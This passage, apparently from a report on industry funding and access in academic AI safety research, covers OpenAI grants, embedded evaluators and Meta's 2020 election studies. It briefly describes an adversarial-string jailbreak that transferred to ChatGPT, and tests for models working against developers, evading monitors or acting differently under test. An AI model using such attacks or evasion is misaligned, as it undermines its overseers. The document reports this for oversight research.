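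Donovan told Columbia Journalism Review that it made no difference whether Meta had pressed the school's dean, Douglas Elmendorf, or he had realised that rich donors would dislike her work, because the project closed either way. By her account, she also tried to move it to another Harvard centre, whose head told her in a private conversation that they lacked the "political capital" to take on someone the dean had targeted.

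She is right that the effect on her would have been the same, but the remedy would be different. If a donor had asked for the closure, the request would have broken a gift agreement that forbade any contact about individual researchers, and someone could have enforced it. If a dean had acted on his own to please a donor, nobody would have broken the agreement, because the donor would have done nothing.

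Only the university's own rules can protect against the second possibility. Donovan told GBH News that she had been "duped" into believing that being at Harvard would protect her. She did not have tenure, and Harvard said her project could not continue without a professor to lead it. A university that takes large gifts from technology companies could give long contracts to staff who study those companies, and let a committee with no role in fundraising decide whether to close their projects.

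## Grants, credits and model access from frontier labs

Few companies pay for a whole university laboratory, as IBM does at MIT. A frontier lab is more likely to give a safety group a grant, free credits to use a model, or greater access to a model than the public has. These arrangements usually involve one professor or one project, so a company can let them lapse without much notice.

### OpenAI's alignment grants

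In 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for outside research on controlling AI systems much smarter than the people supervising them. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced grants of $100,000 to $2 million for academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants did not need experience in alignment.

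OpenAI's list of the topics that interested it most included weak-to-strong generalisation (whether a powerful model can learn good behaviour from a weaker supervisor), interpretability (what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (using AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems). The list was open-ended, but the money was for technical research, which would not have included a study of how ChatGPT was affecting its users.

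According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), OpenAI accepted fewer than 2% of applications. Since no award was below $100,000, it could make at most 100. A funder this selective can easily choose only researchers whose approach it already likes, which is how industrial selection would begin. The low acceptance rate doesn't show that OpenAI chose in this way.

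The grants came with light conditions. OpenAI told applicants that it would generally pay universities in the form of a gift. It asked for a brief email every quarter and a write-up at the end, and it expected researchers to publish their results but did not ask to approve papers. Universities could negotiate their own agreements, so individual contracts may have included more conditions. OpenAI paid some longer grants in yearly instalments after a "lightweight review of progress", which gave it a chance to stop funding early.

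OpenAI also limited overhead to 10% of a project's direct costs. A university could keep $50,000 of a $550,000 grant, leaving the researchers $500,000. At an illustrative rate of 60%, the researchers would have about $344,000. The limit helps the researchers, but the university has to cover the rest of its building and administrative costs from other sources.

OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money for its student fellowships directly to students so that no intermediary could decide how to use it. This could protect students from supervisors who wanted the money for something else, but it could also leave the university's contracts office, which normally hears of company money, unaware of the payments. OpenAI also invited grant winners to an online workspace with its own researchers and planned office hours for them. This gave the winners expert advice and gave OpenAI an early view of their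 work and a chance to meet people it might hire.

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever both contributed to the grant programme, and both left OpenAI in May 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* cites a later New Yorker report that the company had dissolved its superalignment team. Researchers whose grants were still running lost the people at OpenAI who had wanted their work. Neither side broke any terms, because a gift does not oblige the company to stay interested in the research.

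In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship for external researchers, to run from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing resources and advice from OpenAI staff, and must produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. They get no access to the company's internal systems, according to The Next Web, so they study its models much as paying customers would.

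OpenAI has also paid for research on how its products affect people. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 entries, which the company's own experts reviewed. OpenAI published its criteria for another programme, on teenagers' development. Reviewers would value projects that could produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings favoured AI companies, which is a good rule to have in writing. They would also value work that complemented OpenAI's internal research, and might prefer studies involving ChatGPT. The preference for ChatGPT could lead to more scrutiny of OpenAI's own product. The preference for complementary work is more worrying, because reviewers might not think a study that contradicted the internal research complemented it.

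### Credits for whole universities

OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) announced $50 million in research grants, computing funds and credits for 15 institutions: 13 universities and university systems, a children's hospital and a public library. That averages $3.3 million each, though OpenAI did not say how it would divide the money. The company chose the members. The University of Mississippi's *UM Joins International Collective to Advance AI in Education, Research* (2025) says the university was among those invited.

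Most of the examples in OpenAI's announcement concern medicine, teaching and libraries. Oxford would transcribe rare texts and Howard University would develop courses. The closest to safety was a project at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital on aligning AI with human values in medical decisions. MIT's students and faculty would be able to train and adjust their own models, which could also help safety researchers. The University of Michigan's agreement includes joint projects with OpenAI, according to the university's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*. In a joint project, the company's researchers would normally see the results as they come in, whatever the contract's publication terms.

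Credits cost a company less than their face value if it makes a profit on queries, and unlike cash, they work only on its own products. A group that wants to compare five labs' chatbots needs credits from all five or money to pay for the rest, and is likely to study the free one most. The extra scrutiny could embarrass the company that gave the credits more than its rivals. But a department that builds its courses and research tools on one company's models will also have more to lose by falling out with that company.

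Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reports that Google and Google DeepMind place student researchers and fellows in their teams for several months, sometimes to work on safety. Microsoft and Meta fund outside research through grants and residencies.

### Company money that someone else gives out

Academics who are wary of the labs, such as Stephen Casper, may still accept the labs' money through a third party. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a fund that works this way, the Alignment Project. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million from backers including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. After OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, AISI put the total at £27 million and announced the first 60 grantees.

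OpenAI gave the fund £5.6 million, about a fifth of its total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not affect how the fund picks projects and only lets the fund pay for more of those that experts have already approved. Projects usually receive £50,000 to £1 million.

| Programme | What one recipient gets | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $100,000 to $2 million, or $150,000 for a graduate student | OpenAI |
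| NextGenAI | $3.3 million on average, partly in credits | OpenAI, by invitation |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, computing and advice for about five months | OpenAI |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes with computing | UK AISI |

When a third party such as AISI distributes a lab's money, the lab cannot choose its own critics, but it can still stop giving. If OpenAI disliked the 60 projects, it could decline to give another £5.6 million, and AISI would know this when choosing them. This threat is weaker when a programme has many funders.

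A third party that manages company grants can also shut down. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with several philanthropies, paid for the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute managed at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, took over the fund. This ended whatever protection Meridian had given researchers from the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent obstacles.

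Neither fund solves the problem of access. OpenAI argues that labs are best placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, and that outsiders should explore theories and unusual ideas that don't fit any company's plans. The Alignment Project's subjects include game theory and cryptography. This division of labour is reasonable for inventing new methods, but it would leave each company to check the safety of its own models.

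### What each level of access allows

Casper and co-authors argued in 2024 that an auditor who can only send queries to a model cannot do a rigorous audit. Researchers can have several deeper kinds of access, and each lets them answer questions they could not answer with the one before it.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Can a user trick the product into giving dangerous instructions? | What could the model do if its filters failed? |
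| Queries without the usual filters | How much does the model know about making weapons? | Would a little extra training undo its refusals? |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on the researcher's examples | How many examples does it take to make the model comply? | What changed inside the model? |
| Weights and activations, the values computed inside the model as it works | Does the model process a question differently when it seems to be a test? | Did its training reward deception? |
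| Training data and internal records | Has the model misbehaved inside the company? | What did the company fail to record? |

A company can offer fine-tuning without handing over a model's weights by running the training on its own computers. It has good reason to be careful with the weights, because anyone who obtains them can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson's 2023 attack on chatbots shows what a university team can do without special help. The team developed the attack on models whose weights were public, where it could calculate which changes of wording made a forbidden answer more likely. Some of the resulting strings of text also worked on ChatGPT, to which the team had only ordinary access. The experiment showed that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail, but not why, or whether OpenAI already knew.

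Public weights remain the easiest way for a professor to work at the deeper levels of access. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models with public weights. One suggested question is whether fine-tuning can make a model better at defending computer systems without improving its ability to attack them as much. The company cannot take back a model it has published, so a researcher who runs out of credits can keep working with it elsewhere.

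Testing safety claims about private models often requires several kinds of access at once. thezvi lists four claims that Apollo Research, one of the organisations now working inside OpenAI, is testing. The first is that training did not encourage a model to work against its developers, and testing it requires training data and copies of the model saved during training. The second is that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, which Apollo can check by running its own tests. The third is that no model has tried it during internal use, which requires OpenAI's logs. The fourth is that OpenAI would detect a model's reasoning about such a plan, which requires access to the monitoring systems. A professor with an ordinary account could partly test the second claim but could do very little to test the others.

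### A test that the company had to approve

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had far more access than usual when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model as well as the final one, and let METR read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. METR could therefore study the model without the product's filters and check whether its reasoning matched its behaviour. But METR used the model through OpenAI's servers, so it could not examine the weights. It also warned that one measurement depended heavily on its own choices of method.

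METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. A legal review can protect trade secrets, but it is harder to see why a safety finding should need the communications team's approval.

METR is not a university, and some universities would have trouble signing such terms. If Harvard applied its rule against sponsor approval to model access, its laboratories could not have done this evaluation. Harvard could make an exception because no money was changing hands, but its researchers would then have given a company a veto that the university does not allow its sponsors.

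OpenAI says outside teams have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that for GPT-5 the tests covered deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work, among other risks. Universities can contribute expertise in all of these areas. But a professor who must publish to keep students employed takes a bigger risk than a testing organisation does by starting work that someone else can hold back from publication.

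### Testing without permission

A researcher can avoid these agreements by using an ordinary account, but the company's terms of use then apply. These terms usually forbid using a model for dangerous purposes or getting around its safeguards, which researchers often attempt in safety tests. The company could close the account in the middle of a study or, in theory, sue. These risks may lead researchers to choose safer topics even if the company never threatens them.

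In 2024, Longpre and co-authors proposed a safe harbour for this problem, in which a company would promise not to take legal action against people who test its models in good faith. To be useful, the promise should also protect their accounts from suspension, because losing access can end a project just as a lawsuit can.

It is hard to decide who is acting in good faith. Criminals could call themselves researchers, so a company needs some conditions, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. If the company alone decides who meets them, it can exclude a critic for reasons that sound technical. An independent panel, or the researcher's own university, could decide instead.

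The agreements that labs made with evaluators in 2026 give a few chosen organisations part of this protection. METR, for example, has a contract that lets it publish criticism of Anthropic. A professor with an ordinary account can rely only on the terms of use, which the company writes and can change. Most labs still have a reason to avoid disputes, since they want researchers to report flaws before attackers find them.

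### Whether academics can become embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's risk assessors use. Employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues. The team may not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

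Anthropic plans three levels of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes.

| Level | What evaluators see | Whether they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Highest | Roughly what an employee sees | As at the middle level |

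Redactions at the two upper levels must fall into narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, but this does not settle the dispute. These terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

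Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. These criteria do not bar universities, and many professors have the expertise. The independence rule would exclude some of them, because evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. A professor with Anthropic shares could not take part, and on a strict reading, neither could one whose laboratory was funded mostly by Anthropic grants. Professors who had refused company money would be best placed to qualify.

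A small university group is best suited to a narrow investigation at the lowest level, such as the non-profit SecureBio's review of chemical and biological risks. But Anthropic must approve publication at that level, a condition that universities like Harvard refuse to accept from sponsors. Publishing without that approval requires a commitment that a small group would struggle to make.

Time is the main obstacle for university researchers who want to work inside a lab. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI took about 85 working days per person, while Stanford's consulting limit of 13 days a quarter allows about 17 over the same period. A professor could take leave or send a postdoc. A doctoral student could also go, but four months of confidential work might leave nothing to put in a thesis. Shorter visits are possible, but they limit how much researchers can analyse themselves. After the Hugging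 Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they admitted that the agents' judgement was much worse than a person's.

OpenAI's arrangements with its four assessors differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. Goodfire will publish its findings but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

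Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics said these terms fell short of it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, that OpenAI had to approve those employees in advance, and that nobody could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral source, but the complaint matters for academics because OpenAI could use this power to reject a professor who has criticised it.

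OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The practice is new. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But a regulator sends those examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors and could choose different ones next year.

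Until a regulator takes on that role, the labs could accommodate universities by giving small projects the same freedom to publish as large ones. Anthropic already lets evaluators at its middle level publish without approval, subject to redactions they can criticise. It could offer the same right to a professor and two students with one narrow question, who would need a few weeks of access and no desk at the company.

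## Research done with a company's permission: Meta and the 2020 US election studies

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, let a group of academics run experiments on its social networks during the US presidential election. As in the arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators in 2026, outsiders would study a company's system from inside and publish what they found. The project is unusually well documented because an official observer followed it for three years and published his own assessment. The academics studied the programs that rank posts in users' feeds rather than chatbots, but they had to settle the same questions about data, publication and the company's right to refuse.

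### Who chose the academics and who held the data

According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, researchers at Meta started the partnership by approaching Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of NYU. Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* reports that Gary King and Nate Persily had recommended the pair. King and Persily founded Social Science One, which builds partnerships between companies and academics.

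Stroud and Tucker then formed a team of 17 academics. The observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the team came from scholars already connected with Social Science One. He said this saved time but left the team open to the charge that Meta had vetted its members in advance.

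Meta paid to recruit and compensate participants and to collect the data. The academics took no money from Meta for their work on the project, and universities and foundations paid for extras such as research assistants. Some of the academics had other ties to the company, listed in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues. Six declared research funding from Meta, and Stroud also declared paid consulting. Researchers who study social media do not always declare such ties.

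Meta kept the raw data. Its staff wrote the code that prepared the data for analysis, and the academics reviewed and approved that code. The academics could watch Meta's researchers run an analysis on a shared screen, but could not copy individual users' records to their own computers. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees to get such records, but this team had decided not to.

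According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, and Meta could not block any result. The team also registered its plans publicly before it had the data, which made it hard to drop an unwelcome result or choose a more flattering analysis afterwards.

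Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal or privacy reasons or because it was not feasible, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Wagner reported that Meta also would not allow experiments that might create new engineering work, although some academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation. The team could therefore study what happened when Meta removed or reordered parts of the feed, but not whether a better design was possible.

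### The chronological feed experiment

Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithm to decide which posts each user sees first. In the best-known experiment, Andrew Guess of Princeton and his colleagues randomly gave some users a feed with the newest posts at the top, while the others kept the ordinary ranked feed. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had consented. University College Dublin notes that 12 of the study's co-authors came from Meta.

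People given the new feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. But their survey answers did not change significantly on issue positions, political knowledge or affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party.

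Two other experiments published at the same time also found no change in polarisation. In one, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from users' feeds. In the other, Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% for three months. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, on any of the eight main measures of political attitudes.

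These results are good evidence of how a three-month change to a feed affects its users, but they leave open whether years of Facebook use made Americans more hostile to each other. Cunningham (2023), a former Facebook data scientist, argued that the experiments were too small to test that theory. If Facebook had raised hostility by 0.3 standard deviations over ten years, and a different feed would undo this at the same pace, three months would undo 0.0075 standard deviations. That is less than half of the smallest effect on hostility that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect.

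The timing may also have affected the results. Wagner told Hendrix that an election campaign is probably when researchers are least likely to find a fall in polarisation. Ideally, he said, the team would have started almost two years before the vote, but Meta did not offer the opportunity until the spring of 2020.

### Wagner's verdict

Wagner sat in on 350 online meetings and two days of in-person meetings, more than 500 hours in all, and conducted 41 interviews. In an article that *Science* published with the first papers in July 2023, he called the research rigorous, transparent and ethical, and wrote that the results could be trusted. But he concluded that the project was not a model for future work, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta".

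One of Wagner's reasons was that the academics could learn only what Meta's researchers told them. Former employees said that their old colleagues would answer a precise question truthfully but probably would not volunteer anything else. Wagner saw one episode like this. The academics working on one paper wanted data on which users were connected to each other, and understood that Meta had refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that such data could have been available and that another team on the project was using some. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

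Another reason was the order of the papers. The team planned 17, and Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, which they had told Wagner they expected to show the smallest effects. This order meant the first headlines would probably suit the company. However, the experiments were also the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed to the order. The team could have started with a paper broadly describing political information on Facebook. Its lead author was an assistant professor who needed the paper for a tenure case.

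Some of the academics saw the project more favourably. When the papers appeared, Guess called them "a successful model for collaboration" that produced credible evidence and protected users' privacy. Nyhan and colleagues stressed that Meta had no right to approve papers on the basis of their findings. These statements answer the charge that Meta controlled the results. Wagner's complaint was instead that Meta decided what the academics could study and see.

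Others on the project shared his doubts. They praised the access but warned against basing future collaborations on the same arrangement, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023). Tucker and his colleague Jenny Allen later wrote in *Science* that platforms rarely collaborate on such experiments and that a platform's later changes may invalidate the findings. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics summarises their article in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025).

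### How Meta described the findings

The academics controlled their papers but not what Meta said about them. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, wrote that the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of the company's platforms "alone" caused harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed that social media was the only cause. Several of the academics also objected, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Meta objected to "Wired to Split", the headline of *Science*'s print package on the research, and asked for a question mark at the end, but *Science* refused.

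The project's rules did limit this public relations effort. The academics hired their own press team and refused to meet with Meta's press team. When Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected and the company waited. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication, so they had little time to prepare a response.

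### The emergency changes to the feed

The most serious criticism of the experiment came from researchers outside the project. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the 2020 election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The paper by Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

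The ranked feed was the experiment's control condition, so the paper compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had adjusted for an emergency, rather than with Facebook's usual one. It reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% after the election, probably because of Meta's changes.

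A rough calculation gives the possible size of the error. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed was 59. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them. That is 22% below the chronological feed, about half the difference the paper reported. But the fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, nearly halfway through the experiment, so the true correction would probably be smaller. They also defined untrustworthy news differently from Guess and his colleagues.

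The finding on polarisation is harder to correct. A calmer feed than usual might have hidden a harmful effect of the ordinary algorithm. But in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, sources that Facebook had flagged for repeatedly posting misinformation made up less than 1% of what the control group saw, so changing their share alone would probably not have affected people's attitudes much. Nobody outside Meta can settle this, because the public does not know when the company made most of the 63 changes or what each one did.

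*We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* (Tech Policy Press, 2024) reports that the original authors stood by their process and results, and said they had warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) says the original authors also accepted that the emergency changes could have affected the findings.

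Facebook had said publicly at the time that it was changing its algorithm. Courthouse News reports that Wagner told Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, that the researchers on the project had not discussed the changes widely. Meta told Thorp that it had been forthcoming. If both are right, the academics could have asked about the changes but had no routine that required them to.

### The NYU Ad Observatory

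While Tucker was working with Meta's permission, other researchers at NYU were studying Facebook without it. Volunteers for their Ad Observatory installed a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Laura Edelson, a doctoral candidate, led the research. Facebook's own rules required political advertisements to be labelled with who had paid for them, but shortly before the 2020 election she and a colleague found that some were not. At about the same time, Facebook sent them a letter demanding that they stop collecting the data, according to NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school.

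On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and the project's pages. Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021) quotes the company's explanation that the project had used "unauthorized means to access and collect data". Facebook said the extension got around its privacy protections and collected usernames and links to profiles. It also said it had acted in line with its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), with which it had settled privacy charges.

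First Draft's *Facebook deals another blow to transparency over disinformation* reports Edelson's reply that the extension collected anonymised data only from people who had agreed to use it. She also said that Facebook closed the accounts only after her team told the company they were investigating links between disinformation on the platform and the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. The timing gives reason for suspicion but does not prove a motive, since Facebook had been objecting to the extension since the previous autumn.

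The FTC rejected Facebook's use of its order. Two days after the accounts closed, the acting head of the agency's consumer protection bureau wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). He hoped Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims", but added that it was not the FTC's role to resolve individual disputes between Facebook and others.

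By then Facebook had corrected its explanation. ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban* reports that the company now said the researchers had broken its own privacy terms, which it had written in response to the order. Facebook could change those terms or make an exception to them, so closing the researchers' accounts was its own decision.

The Ad Observatory did not need Meta to approve its questions, but it could see only what its volunteers saw and could not change their feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) later overcame the second limit in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, using a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people on X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified hostile political posts, and moving these posts up or down changed how people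 felt about the other party.

Their experiment targeted hostile posts directly, on a different platform and in a different election, so its result does not contradict the Meta studies. It shows that academics can run experiments on a feed without the company's cooperation, though with far fewer people than Meta's experiments had.

### Which safeguards worked

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which academics took part | Stroud and Tucker, after Meta approached them |
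| What to study | The academics, within the limits Meta set |
| How to analyse and describe the results | The lead academic authors |
| Which papers to finish first | Both sides, on the advice of Meta's researchers |
| What data the academics could handle | Meta |
| How the ordinary feed worked during the study | Meta |
| Whether to repeat the project | Meta |

The academics' control of the text was the most effective safeguard. It let them publish results Meta might have disliked, such as the finding that its ranked feed reduced exposure to moderate friends, and then publicly contradict the company's account of their work. The observer also helped, because without him outsiders would probably not have learned about the order of the papers or the dispute over connection data.

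Refusing pay removed one reason to please Meta, but it favoured academics at rich universities. Wagner noted that many researchers in other countries could not afford to work unpaid while hiring their own assistants and press team. He therefore did not want others to copy the rule everywhere.

The publicly registered plans bound the academics but not Meta. Bagchi and colleagues point out that social media companies do not register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knows it is being studied could alter its system to look better. There is no evidence that Meta made the emergency changes for that reason. A contract could require the company to record every important change during a study and give the researchers the list before they publish. A similar clause would help academics who test an AI model through a company's servers, since the company can update the model or its filters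 between tests.

The team deposited anonymised data at the University of Michigan, where other academics can apply to use it for research on elections or to check the findings. They can repeat the analysis but cannot check all of its inputs. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, for example, Facebook's software estimated whether each user was liberal or conservative. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that relying on a platform's categories makes findings harder to replicate.

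David Lazer, one of the project's academics, wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg's Immoderate Proposal* that Meta had not invited any more independent research into the effects of its actions. The European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to remove the need for an invitation by requiring very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to internal data on serious risks. According to Heiss and Freiling, early studies found that many platforms read the rules too narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without a clear reason.

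## What professors must disclose to universities, funders and conferences

Some of the academics on Meta's election project declared other ties to the company when they published their results. Professors may have to report such ties to several bodies. Universities ask about outside work and investments, US government agencies require checks on the researchers they fund, and conferences and journals ask for any ties readers should know about. These bodies seldom see each other's records, so a professor can follow every rule without anyone else having a complete list.

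### Permission for outside work

Many universities limit paid outside work to about one day a week. Carnegie Mellon University's *Consulting by Faculty* (1990) sets that average and requires professors to keep their department heads informed. Stanford allows 13 days a quarter, or 39 over three quarters. The University of California, which includes Berkeley, also allows 39 days a year for faculty on academic-year appointments, and 48 for those appointed for the full year, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual*.

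These limits restrict days but not income, so 39 days at an illustrative fee of $2,500 a day would earn $97,500. They also suit consulting better than split appointments. UC Santa Cruz exempts faculty with appointments below 50% from its annual reports and from advance approval for outside work. A professor who worked 80% of the week for a company and kept a 20% appointment could therefore report less than a colleague who consulted one day a week, though rules on research funding might still apply.

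Stanford University's *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment* requires professors to get approval before founding a company, joining a company's board, or acquiring 5% or more of a company related to their work. They also need prior approval for consulting that substantially overlaps with their research and for an outside job similar to their Stanford work, even during a leave, such as a year doing research at a frontier lab. Before signing a consulting or employment contract, they must give the company a copy of Stanford's terms, which the company must sign or acknowledge.

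One of Stanford's exceptions lets professors serve a US charity without approval if they are paid no more than a modest fee. A professor could argue that this exception covers an unpaid seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Shares, fees and management plans

Universities have separate rules for financial stakes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Compliance with Conflict of Interest in Research Requirements* (2023) applies to everyone named in a proposal or budget for sponsored research. They must report more than $5,000 received in the past 12 months from a company related to their university work, and shares or options of any value in a private company. Interests held by a spouse or dependent child count too.

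Professors must report their financial ties to a publicly traded company if their fees and shares together exceed $5,000. A professor with $3,000 in fees and $1,000 of shares would have nothing to report, but one with $3,000 in fees and $2,500 of shares would. Professors must report with each funding application, every year, and within 30 days of acquiring a new financial interest.

Money that comes through the university is exempt. A company could give a professor's laboratory $1 million without the professor having to report it on this form, while a $6,000 fee paid to the professor would count. The university knows about the gift because it accepted it, but the staff who review conflicts may not connect it with the professor's research. Carnegie Mellon University's *Outside Activities Overview* narrows the gap by requiring researchers to report unpaid advisory roles and any gifts of money,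 goods or services that a company gives them directly for their work.

The university then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research. It considers, for example, whether the results could change the value of a professor's shares. If it finds a conflict, it can write a management plan. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Guidance for Conflict of Interest Management Plans*, the plan may require the professor to tell readers about the interest, accept independent monitoring, hand over part of the work, sell the shares or stop consulting.

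Carnegie Mellon University's *Guidance for Consulting* suggests that a professor may not need a written plan to consult for a company that sponsors their research if they own no shares in it. The company may also make an unrestricted gift to the professor's laboratory if the department approves. The professor should tell the research team about the consulting and take care that students don't feel pressured to work for the company. Students who know about the tie can at least take it into account when the professor advises them on a topic.

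### Federal grants and research without them

The $5,000 threshold comes from a rule of the Public Health Service, the part of the US government that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Until the agency revised the rule in 2011, the threshold was $10,000, and researchers reported only the interests they thought were related to their research. According to a summary by the National University of Natural Medicine, they must now report every interest related to their university responsibilities, and the university decides which ones matter instead of the researcher. The threshold has not risen with prices since, and Calvin University's *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026) still uses $5,000.

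The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much academic computer science, also requires universities to have conflict policies. CSU Channel Islands, a public university in California, notes that funders define a significant interest differently. Carnegie Mellon applies its $5,000 test to all sponsored research and adds any further requirements a funder has. Funders do not normally receive the professors' reports, but the university tells certain funders when it finds a conflict and how it will manage it.

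A funding application triggers these checks, so research without a sponsor may not be checked. Carnegie Mellon asks for reports on unfunded or gift-funded research only case by case. A professor whose research is funded entirely by company gifts might never file the form, while a colleague with one small federal grant on an unrelated subject must file it every year. Someone worried about company influence would rather have the first professor file. That professor still has to inform the department head, but the head may welcome the money.

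Stanford requires yearly disclosure reports from all faculty, whoever funds them. Faculty must also report outside ties that relate to a gift. For example, a professor who already consults for a lab must disclose the consulting in connection with any gift the lab gives them.

### What NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR ask authors

Much AI safety research reaches readers through three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

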